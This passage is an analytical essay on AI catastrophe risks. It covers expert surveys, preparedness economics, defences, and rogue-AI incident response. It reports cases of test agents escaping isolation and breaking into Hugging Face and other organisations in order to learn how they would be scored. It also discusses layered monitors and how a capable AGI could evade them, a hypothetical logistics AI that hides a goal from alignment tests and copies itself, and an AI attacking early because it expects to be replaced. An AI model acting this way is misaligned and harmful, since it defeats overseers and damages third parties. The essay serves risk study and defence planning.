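Denkenberger and colleagues estimated what their plan would achieve for the long-term future. Sandberg's average figures show how the calculation works. He put the chance of losing industry worldwide at 0.09 per cent a year, and expected the preparations to last 20 years and avert 3 per cent of the damage to humanity's long-term potential. With his 7 per cent estimate of that damage, the benefit is roughly

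0.0009 × 20 × 0.07 × 0.03 ≈ 0.00004,

or 0.004 per cent of humanity's long-term potential, for about $50 million. The averages based partly on the conference poll were 0.3 per cent a year, 25 years, 16 per cent damage and 40 per cent averted. These give 0.48 per cent for about $30 million, more than a hundred times as much.

The paper compares this with AGI safety research, assuming that funders have already spent $3 billion on that research. With either set of figures, Denkenberger and colleagues were about 99 per cent confident that the next dollar would do more good spent preparing for a loss of industry. After the first $30 million, their confidence was 88 per cent with the poll-based figures and only about 50 per cent with Sandberg's. They had spent years working on loss of industry, and they warn that errors in the model would lower their confidence. The result supports a small first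 investment in a field that had received less than $100,000 directly, but University of Alaska Fairbanks' *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics* reports that AI safety should still receive more money in total.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is no comparable plan against slow erosion. They propose tracking how much of the economy goes to workers and to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. Barak proposes spreading the economic gains widely through a stronger social safety net. This would help people withstand a shock and give them less reason to turn on each other, but it could also make them dependent on the state, which worries Kulveit and colleagues.

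### Objections to preparing for collapse

Defenders against a cascade don't need to predict its cause. A water company that can pump for two weeks without the grid is better off whether a hacker, a virus or a war cut the power. This answers the objection that these scenarios are too vague to prepare for, even though Barak agrees that the hot mess is unpredictable. Kasirzadeh's answer is weaker. She argues that complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to warning signs and critical thresholds, but she leaves others to work out what the thresholds are.

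The objection is stronger against slow erosion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* makes one version more concrete with a flowchart in which capable AI is widely adopted, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. The flowchart at least shows where to intervene, which is in making sure people can meet their needs without a wage. But nobody has established how far workers' share of income would have to fall before a government should act, or which action would restore their influence.

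The case for backup power and emergency food mostly doesn't depend on AI, and a government should fund many of these measures because of solar storms and natural pandemics alone. AI strengthens the case for going further, because ordinary plans usually assume that help will come from outside the affected area, and attackers with capable AI might disable many grids at once. Planners also need to check that the backups don't depend on AI. An emergency call centre that runs on the same cloud service as everything else will fail when that service does.

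The hardest objection is that stores and shelters would be useless against a hostile superintelligence. If such a system tried to kill everyone and could act freely, it could find the shelters and jam the radios. No published estimate of the value of emergency food applies to that case. But a rogue AGI might need human power stations and data centres for some time, and Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might deliberately cut off electricity worldwide to stop it. Without preparation, a shutdown could starve billions of people, so governments would be unlikely to order one. A society that could feed itself without the grid could realistically choose a shutdown, provided it acted before the AGI had its own source of power.

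## Estimating how likely each threat is

Keeping a country's people alive for months without a power grid, building vaccine factories, and maintaining courts that can restrain an automated army are all expensive. Which of these a government should pay for first depends partly on which threat is most likely. No AI catastrophe has happened, so people have to estimate the likelihoods from expert opinion, the record of smaller incidents, and trials that measure how much AI helps people do harm.

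### What safety researchers expected in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. Seventy-five people (56 per cent) replied. They did so in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so their answers are not a current forecast.

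Three of the scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals: one system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, many systems that learn to seek influence and then fail disastrously, and systems that pursue easily measured targets until people lose some of their influence over the future. The remaining two were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse. The median answer for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other" was 20 per cent.

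Despite this near-tie, individual respondents thought some scenarios likelier than others. Almost all of them (96 per cent) gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less, and every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

Ranking threats by published medians can also underrate a threat that a survey has split into several parts. The medians for the three scenarios about AI with the wrong goals add up to between 30 and 37.5 per cent, but when Clarke and colleagues added each person's own three answers, the median total was 50 per cent. The totals differ because one person's high estimate for a scenario adds a lot to that person's total but hardly changes the scenario's median.

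The options also fit these threats poorly. None described a seizure of power or a societal collapse, so a respondent who feared an AI-backed dictator had to choose between misuse and "other". Clarke and colleagues concede that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive and call their results signposts. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said that, since entering the field, they had come to think a sudden takeover by a single system less likely.

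### Newer surveys

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to separating the threats. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 risks, using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would have catastrophic effects by 2030, first assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective steps.

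| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards | Nearest kind of threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Rogue AGI, misuse or accident |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Misuse |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | Power concentration, including seizure of power |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Rogue AGI |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | A cause of several threats |

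The panel evidently saw little difference between the chances of catastrophe from misuse, from concentrated power and from misaligned AI. Another panel could easily have put the rows in a different order, since the 95 per cent confidence interval is 15.1 to 27.5 for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1 to 24.8 for power centralisation. Adding the rows together would count some disasters more than once, because categories such as dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap.

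Power centralisation also covers much more than a coup. Saeri and colleagues include the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some of the 18 per cent may concern inequality. The experts rated only the risks they knew well, and people tend to study dangers they consider serious, which may have raised every figure in the table. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, 26.8 per cent picked weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5 per cent picked power centralisation, while misalignment did not make the top five.

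AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, found that fewer of them were concerned about rogue AI than about several other threats. It published its latest results in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), between 69 and 72 per cent of respondents saw grounds for substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years about each of dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian governments controlling their populations, and growing inequality. The figure was 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals and 83 per cent for false information, the highest of all.

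How much people worry about a threat can depend on more than how likely they think it is. Someone may worry more about a common harm than about a rare one that would kill everybody, and less about a danger that other people are already dealing with. The respondents who ranked badly aligned AI so low also gave a median chance of 10 per cent, and a mean of 18.3 per cent, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

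A smaller poll had similar results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of the 103 AI researchers Cybernews questioned in early October 2026 thought the main dangers lay in how people use AI and in its effects on society. But 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible.

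The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026. The institute questioned AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and asked about a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans. The median expert gave these chances of a catastrophe caused by AI:

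| Speed of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures don't divide the risk by threat, but two other questions help. One concerned a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from accidental errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, then from military systems, and then from transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

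The median expert also saw roughly a 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This is five times the median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 in the same scenario, but that doesn't make a seizure of power five times as likely as a rogue AGI. Democracies can fail without AI or through elections rather than coups, and a country that became authoritarian could become democratic again.

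### How wording and respondents change the answer

Much of the difference between surveys comes from the size of the event they ask about. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as lasting authoritarian rule. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, whereas the institute's threshold would require more than 800 million deaths. This helps explain why the panel gave several risks around 20 per cent by 2030, while the institute's experts gave all AI catastrophes together 1 per cent at most. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their own thresholds may not be equally severe. Lasting authoritarian rule could be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, in which case the panel's figure for power centralisation describes a worse event than its figure for weapons.

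The severity threshold also seems to affect which threat ranks first. Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks led for harms that kill 50 people, while misuse, dangerous capabilities and concentrated power led for harms that kill a million. In 2020, when the question was about permanent ruin, the median respondent put half the probability on AI systems with the wrong goals. Different people answered in different years, so this is only suggestive. A plausible reason for the pattern is that few people who misuse AI want everyone dead and most equipment failures stay local. A planner worried mainly about extinction should give more weight to rogue AGI than one who wants to prevent a disaster on the scale of a bad pandemic.

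Even small changes in a question's wording can shift researchers' estimates. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when it would be possible to automate every occupation. According to Portfolio, the first group saw a 50 per cent chance by 2042 and the second by 2098, though the two questions sound almost identical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the previous round, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

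Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in an AI Impacts survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. A question that mentions extinction makes people think of it. When another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, only 3 per cent named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud. But someone could easily cite AI researchers in support of opposite claims by choosing one survey or the other.

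Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted AI Impacts' question for the audience of an event at Harvard. The median answer before the event was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend a talk on AI catastrophe are likely to be worried about it already, but the organisers had also added a word to the question and asked it more than two years later, which may explain part of the gap.

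People who disagree about the danger from AI may still disagree after working on the question together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such an effort by 22 people. The worried group, all specialists in the subject, gave a 20 per cent chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent, so an average of the two figures would represent neither group's view.

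Low response rates are another problem. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and 1,489 people answered some version of the question about extinction or permanent loss of power. About half of those gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. The true share among everyone invited could therefore range from about 4 per cent, if nobody else would have said so, to about 96 per cent, if everybody else would have. Neither extreme is believable, and AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its methods are. But the replies alone can't show how the people who didn't answer would have responded.

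The AI Impacts survey may understate how worried the field is about fast progress, because its sample is short of company staff. It was drawn from academic conferences and a journal, where the leading companies publish less than they used to. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical than company staff that AI would improve itself explosively. The participants' most frequent concerns included the concentration of power, so rogue AGI was not clearly their main worry.

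Public warnings from insiders are the least representative evidence. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. One, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about half, and another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said at least 10 per cent. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that most of those who agreed had something to say. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His experience makes this worth taking seriously, but it includes no number that could be compared with a figure for misuse.

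In surveys that asked the same experts about several threats at a catastrophic scale, the estimates for misuse, concentrated power and misaligned AI were close together. This evidence is rough, but anyone who treats one of the three as ten times more likely than the others needs evidence from outside these surveys.

### AI agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the OpenAI researchers who ran the test did not know this was happening. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech news site SMARTmania, reports their findings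 that some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test would score them.

At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute then looked for similar behaviour in a simulation. The Next Web reported in September, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against dangerous cyber work. The increase may reflect greater skill as much as greater inclination to attack, because the rates include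 only completed attacks.

None of these agents met the definition of a rogue AGI. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but the attack served a goal their test had given them, and OpenAI contained them afterwards. Whether they were AGI is a matter of opinion, since 22.3 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI already existed. The attack was an accident because no person intended the harm. Anthropic's cases were also accidents, and people's mistakes played at least as large a part in them because the tests were misconfigured.

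### Bounded misalignment

Shortly before the Hugging Face attack became public, Barak described such failures as "bounded misalignment" in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. He argues that when current models fail at a task, they still do something related to it. They may follow the letter of their instructions but not the purpose, or, to finish the task, break rules the user would obviously have wanted them to keep. They don't pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal.

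If that is right, people can use AI to watch AI. Suppose one model writes software and another has instructions to report any attempt to break into outside computers. Because the two share no secret goal, they have no reason to collude. The monitor may miss an attempt, but a second monitor or better instructions will improve the odds of catching it. If the models did share a secret goal, adding monitors would be useless. People would also have to rely on weaker models to watch stronger ones, since they could trust the weaker ones more.

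The motive METR found fits this description well, because wanting to know how a test is scored is closely related to doing well on it. The scale of the cooperation is more troubling. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that their developer would have forbidden, and an optimist might have hoped that some would refuse and raise the alarm. Still, agents working on the same test can cooperate without any hidden goal. A monitor that concealed a break-in despite instructions to report it would be much stronger evidence against Barak.

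He acknowledges that he doesn't define the idea precisely or try to prove that most current failures are bounded, and that he can't rule out scheming by more capable models. He adds that a bounded failure could still do enormous harm inside a power grid or a weapons system. He worries in particular about AI that helps to build its successors, because he thinks misalignment is then very likely to grow or shrink rather than stay level.

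Whether misalignment grows or shrinks with each generation of AI matters because small changes compound. In a hypothetical case where it grew by 5 per cent per generation, after twenty generations it would be 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7 times its starting level. If it shrank by 5 per cent each time, it would fall to 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36 times that level. Misalignment would end up more than seven times higher in the first case than in the second, yet the two would be hard to tell apart after one or two generations. Barak is optimistic that safety work can make misalignment shrink. The incidents of 2026 don't refute him, but they make rogue AGI more credible because they show large numbers of agents taking harmful, unauthorised action together outside the environment meant to contain them.

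### Recorded misuse and political uses

People have also deliberately used AI for attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. Ordinary crime is far more common. The Forecasting Research Institute cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025, about double the figure for 2022, though nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI. Its experts expect reported losses in 2031 of $70 billion if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow.

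Governments also use AI to hold on to power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This shows that rulers will pay for AI that makes them less dependent on their citizens' consent. The same mechanism is behind more extreme scenarios, such as an army of robots that obeys one man, though facial recognition is a long way from that.

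The public record is also easier to compile for some threats than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct what happened from their agents' logs, and they chose to publish it. When someone downloads an open model and uses it for fraud, the developer has no logs to examine. An engineer who plants a secret loyalty in a model causes no incident until he uses it.

### Why the count of incidents misleads

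Even a complete record would not settle which threat is most likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that in one year there are 1,000 accidents with AI and ten deliberate attacks. Each accident has a one in 10 million chance of killing a million people, because most accidents are small and somebody soon notices them. Each attack has a one in 5,000 chance, because the attackers are trying to kill people and will avoid whatever would stop them. The expected number of catastrophes in the year is then

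accidents: 1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.0001

attacks: 10 × 1/5,000 = 0.002.

In this example, accidents outnumber attacks a hundred to one, but the catastrophe is twenty times as likely to come from an attack as from an accident. With other numbers, accidents would be the more likely cause. People can observe how many incidents occur, but the answer depends mainly on the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe, which they can't observe.

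Suppose the same example also includes a 2 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup each year, but only after the armed forces have replaced most of their soldiers with robots. Until then, there will be no AI-enabled coups on record, whether the later risk is zero, 2 or 20 per cent a year. A planner would learn little even from five years with robot soldiers, because the chance of seeing no coup in that time is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. The same reasoning applies to rogue AGI, since AI systems able to resist being switched off may not exist yet.

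Incidents are more useful for showing that a step in an argument can happen. Since July 2026, for example, a sceptic can no longer say that agents would never coordinate an attack on a real company without anyone telling them to. A planner can go through each scenario and note which steps people have observed in the real world, which they have seen only in simulation, and which remain speculation.

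### Trials of how much AI helps

Experiments can measure some of those steps directly. The best evidence on biological misuse is a trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks in biology. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

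This result is reassuring, but not as much as it looks. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so everything turns on nine successes. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038,

which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −9 to +6 percentage points. AI might have nearly doubled the success rate, or made the novices much worse, and the trial could easily have missed either effect. It does make it unlikely that the AI of the time turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

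The participants also used models from the middle of 2025. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that the UK AI Security Institute scored the feasibility of AI-written laboratory protocols on a ten-point scale. Protocols for bacteriology and virology passed the institute's threshold of five during 2025, and by 2026 those for bacteriology scored close to nine. These scores are a good reason to run another trial with people doing the lab work, but they can't replace one, because a better protocol doesn't give anyone manual skill or a licensed supplier.

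Trials like this measure only one of the steps in an attack. The volunteers had a laboratory and no need to hide, whereas a terrorist would have to find equipment and materials without attracting attention. But a terrorist might also be a trained biologist, or have years to practise. Estimating the likelihood of an attack also requires knowing how many people want to carry one out, which no experiment can measure.

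The closest experiments to a test of seizure of power concern persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. That weakens one of the more hopeful points about gradual power concentration, that people's defences against persuasion may already be quite good. A leader who controlled such a system could use it to win votes or to make an unlawful order sound reasonable.

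But a donation is a small act, and the donor has usually heard no argument against it that day. Voters hear from several parties, and a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd risks much more than a few pounds. Opponents could also use equally persuasive systems, unless one side had exclusive access. An experiment in which rival AI systems argued for opposite candidates would therefore be a better guide to political power than another contest between an AI system and a human canvasser.

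## Checking which defences work against which threats

Experts give similar odds to catastrophes from misuse, concentrated power and misaligned AI, so a government can't use likelihood alone to decide which defences to build first. It also needs to know which threats each defence could interrupt. The table compares six defences with the four threats. "Good" evidence means people have used the defence against the same kind of harm and know roughly how well it works. "Fair" means it has worked against something similar, such as a natural epidemic. "Weak" means the support comes from arguments, exercises or expert opinion.

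| Defence | Rogue AGI | Misuse | Seizure of power | Societal collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence | Removes one weapon and one means of blackmail, but leaves the AGI free. Evidence: weak | Makes pathogens harder to obtain and shortens outbreaks. Evidence: fair | No direct effect | Keeps enough people well to run power and water. Evidence: fair |
| Software security | Makes it harder for the AGI to copy itself and take over machines. Evidence: weak | Removes the flaws that attackers use. Evidence: good for ordinary attacks, weak for far more capable AI | Stops a plotter who has to break in, but not one with lawful control. Evidence: weak | Prevents one cause of long blackouts. Evidence: fair |
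| Incident response for AI systems | Cuts the AGI off from computers, networks and electricity. Evidence: weak | Traces attackers and closes their accounts, but can't withdraw a downloaded model. Evidence: fair | Helps little if the plotter commands the responders. Evidence: weak | Halts automated systems before a failure spreads. Evidence: fair |
| Protection of public information | Makes it harder for the AGI to deceive or recruit people. Evidence: weak | Exposes fakes and fraud. Evidence: weak | Helps people see through a pretext for emergency rule. Evidence: weak | Keeps emergency instructions believable. Evidence: weak |
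| Audits of AI developers | May find hidden goals before release. Evidence: weak | Check safeguards and protection against theft. Evidence: weak | May expose secret loyalties or exclusive access. Evidence: weak | May find faults before a system runs vital services. Evidence: weak |
| Backup infrastructure | Lets people survive a shutdown ordered to stop the AGI. Evidence: weak | Limits the damage from an attack on the grid. Evidence: good for local attacks | Keeps courts and opponents in touch with each other. Evidence: weak | Keeps water, food and messages moving. Evidence: good for local failures, weak for global ones |

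The evidence that these defences work is strongest for misuse and collapse, because people have long dealt with hackers, epidemics and blackouts. It is weak for rogue AGI because nobody has faced one. Most of these defences do little against a seizure of power, since they protect a state from attackers and the person seizing power may already run the state. Courts and rules about military command are more useful against that threat.

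Audits of AI developers are not strictly defensive preparation, but a government will still have to compare them with the alternatives. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes. After three rounds of questions, the experts had only limited optimism about the measures' feasibility.

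### Attack and defence in different fields

Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, rate the offence-defence balance field by field. They think attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in software, but are unsure about propaganda and the physical protection of places such as power stations. They call these ratings speculative.

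In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that AI will end up helping defenders of software more than attackers. Software is insecure partly because companies earn more from adding features than from fixing flaws, which often harm other people instead of the company. By contrast, Donald Knuth stopped adding features to his typesetting program TeX in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since, and the program is now nearly free of them. If AI makes programming almost free, companies can do both at once. AI may also make it practical to formally verify large programs, which means proving mathematically that they do what their specifications require. A hospital that can't afford security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch its network all night.

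These two views conflict less than they seem to, because Otto and SammyDMartin are rating the present balance between attackers and defenders, while Barak is predicting a later one and accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner. The harder question is whether defenders will use the defences they have. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann point out in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that researchers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure computer systems since the 1960s and 1970s. Few companies use them, because software worth trillions of dollars is already built on insecure foundations. The paper predicts that after a huge breach, people would put even more effort into familiar methods that don't work.

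They suggest growing secure systems beside the old ones until the new systems make the old ones obsolete, as personal computers did to mainframes. Cities prepare for earthquakes in a similar way when they require owners to strengthen buildings during renovation. Cheap AI programming would make this transition easier, which supports Barak's forecast. But a power company would still have to test the new software on old equipment and find a time to switch over, so his forecast is more convincing for a popular web browser than for the controls of a 30-year-old pumping station.

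Barak is less sure who will have the advantage in biology, where attacks are rare partly because it is hard in practice to make and spread a pathogen unnoticed. According to Otto and SammyDMartin, much depends on whether people can detect an outbreak and make a vaccine faster than an attacker can create another pathogen. Vaccines that spread from person to person might be fast enough, they say, but governments or the public might not accept them.

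Preventing the attack would be harder. Peterson and colleagues think that finding every secret laboratory would take roughly as much monitoring as a surveillance state carries out, and they note that the illegal drug trade survives existing monitoring. This favours defences that still work after a release, such as masks, clean indoor air and factories ready to make vaccines.

The prospects for protecting public information are the least clear. Publishers could attach a record of where each picture came from, but this doesn't help against a genuine picture with a misleading caption. A judge or minister could have an AI adviser that points out attempts at manipulation, but Otto and SammyDMartin leave open whether it could reliably protect someone from arguments tailored to their weaknesses.

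### Whether well-behaved AGIs could stop a rogue one

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that in many scenarios, AGIs used by companies and governments would fail to stop a rogue AGI. Attack may be easier than defence. People may not trust even a good AGI with the power it would need to defend them, and responsible owners would be reluctant to use one aggressively. The defenders may also lack resources.

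Suppose a company's AGI discovers a rogue AGI hiding copies of itself on servers belonging to 10,000 businesses in 60 countries. The quickest remedy would be to break into the servers and delete the copies, but the company would be committing thousands of crimes. While the company asks for permission instead, the rogue AGI keeps copying itself.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or societal resilience would solve the problem. He sees only extreme alternatives. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI, or build friendly AGIs that act against rogue ones without accepting human correction. They could also set up an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these, and that some could end in disaster if done imperfectly.

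Otto and SammyDMartin examine the legal problem. A private security firm can protect its clients' computers but can do little elsewhere. The police may have to wait until an AI breaks a law, and have no authority abroad. An army can act abroad, but another country may treat that as an act of war. Some owners might want their AI to take over because they think it would govern better, and would refuse to let anyone stop it.

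The legal obstacle is probably the easiest to reduce. A legislature could decide in advance who may remove a rogue AI from private computers, and require a judge's approval and a time limit. Defenders have advantages that a rogue AGI lacks, including lawful access to money and staff, public credibility and the help of the authorities. Trust is harder to establish, because people would have to be confident that the defending AGI was itself aligned, and they may not know how to check.

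Barak offers a more general reason for hope. If more computing power produces more intelligence, and well-behaved systems have most of the computing power, they should be able to predict an attacker's strategies and find moves it hasn't thought of. But that computing power helps only if it is used for defence. If well-behaved systems had 99 per cent of the world's AI chips and spent nearly all their time on customers' work, a rogue AGI might still use more chips for its attack than anyone was using to defend against it. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could win if they came to outnumber people and control more resources.

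### What several imperfect defences can do

Otto and SammyDMartin recommend several layers of defence, so that one layer may catch what another misses. They imagine a logistics system called LogiCore-7 that passes its alignment tests but has a hidden goal of gaining more control over its network. It hides copies of itself in other systems and exploits small flaws in warehouse equipment. Security monitors detect unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitoring service detects that the system is using too much computing power. Staff at a crisis centre connect the two warnings and isolate the servers before the system can do more.

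A simple calculation explains the appeal of layers. If an attack has to pass three independent checks and each check misses one attack in five, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or less than 1 per cent. But a capable AGI would look for a method that defeats all the checks at once. If it finds one 5 per cent of the time, the chance of failure rises to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058,

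about seven times as high. Adding a fourth check that shares the weakness would hardly help. An independent one, such as an inspector who reads the electricity meter at the data centre, might.

Layers also have to protect every route to takeover. Under Otto and SammyDMartin's "single domain theorem", the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in any one field where winning is enough for a takeover. Suppose there are five such fields and defenders stop 98 per cent of attacks in each. The chance of stopping a campaign that tries all five is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. If the AGI survives each failure and can run the campaign ten times in total, the chance of stopping all ten falls to about 36 per cent.

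The theorem is true almost by definition, so the practical question is whether any single field is enough. A deadly virus might kill most people but leave the AGI without workers to maintain its power stations. An AGI with enough robots wouldn't need those workers, so the number of robots it could control is worth tracking.

The LogiCore-7 story also makes defence easy, because the system leaves traces that people understand and waits while they discuss what to do. It illustrates how layered defences could work, but it is not evidence that they would work against an AGI that had studied the same monitors.

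But not every rogue AI would be so capable. Otto and SammyDMartin think a system might attack early, with poor odds, because it expects its developer to replace it, wants something short of world control, or overestimates itself. Ordinary defences could defeat such an attack, and its failure would give everyone a warning. Byrnes's pessimism seems justified for a superintelligence already free to act, but much less so for the weaker systems that might come first.

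### Planning for loss of control

The American research organisation RAND has studied what a government would do after such an attack began. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior US security officials. They first faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computers worldwide.

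Participants in the exercise wanted very different responses depending on whether they thought China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible, and some of these were incompatible. A government that retaliated against China for something a rogue AI had done might start a war and lose a partner it needed to stop the AI. Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread as widely as it had in the exercise. They wanted secure communications, backups for essential services, experts who could quickly analyse an AI system, and a plan for finding infected machines and shutting them down.

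The exercise reveals gaps in planning, but it can't measure how likely a response is to succeed, because its designers had decided that the agents would spread everywhere before the players identified them. Faster detection would have changed the problem, although the people running OpenAI's test in July 2026 didn't notice that their own agents were attacking Hugging Face.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from RAND, examines three last resorts: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that hunts the rogue system. According to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, shutting down the internet may be practically impossible because it has so many cables and alternative routes, and the rogue AI might turn the hunting AI to its own use. A pulse strong enough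 to disable data centres could also destroy the power grid that people need to survive.

More limited measures may work if responders use them early. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents from incidents in which an AI deliberately resists control. Accidents call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. Responders need a planned escalation against a hostile AI, because it will adapt to each measure.

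| Severity | Accident | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Automatic off-switches and points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| Middle | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and separation of national networks | Shutdown of networks and denial of computing power, with other countries' help |
| Highest | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, even at catastrophic cost |

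In the first hours, responders may not know which kind of incident they face, which is a good reason to start with measures that are quick to reverse. If a bank disconnects its AI agents for an hour, it loses some business, but people may die if a government cuts off a region's electricity.

Containing a hostile AI isn't enough. Gruetzemacher warns that it may leave dormant copies on scattered devices, so people who restore the networks before removing those copies would face the same threat again. Removal could also be the weakest part of the plan, because nobody can be certain that the last copy is gone.

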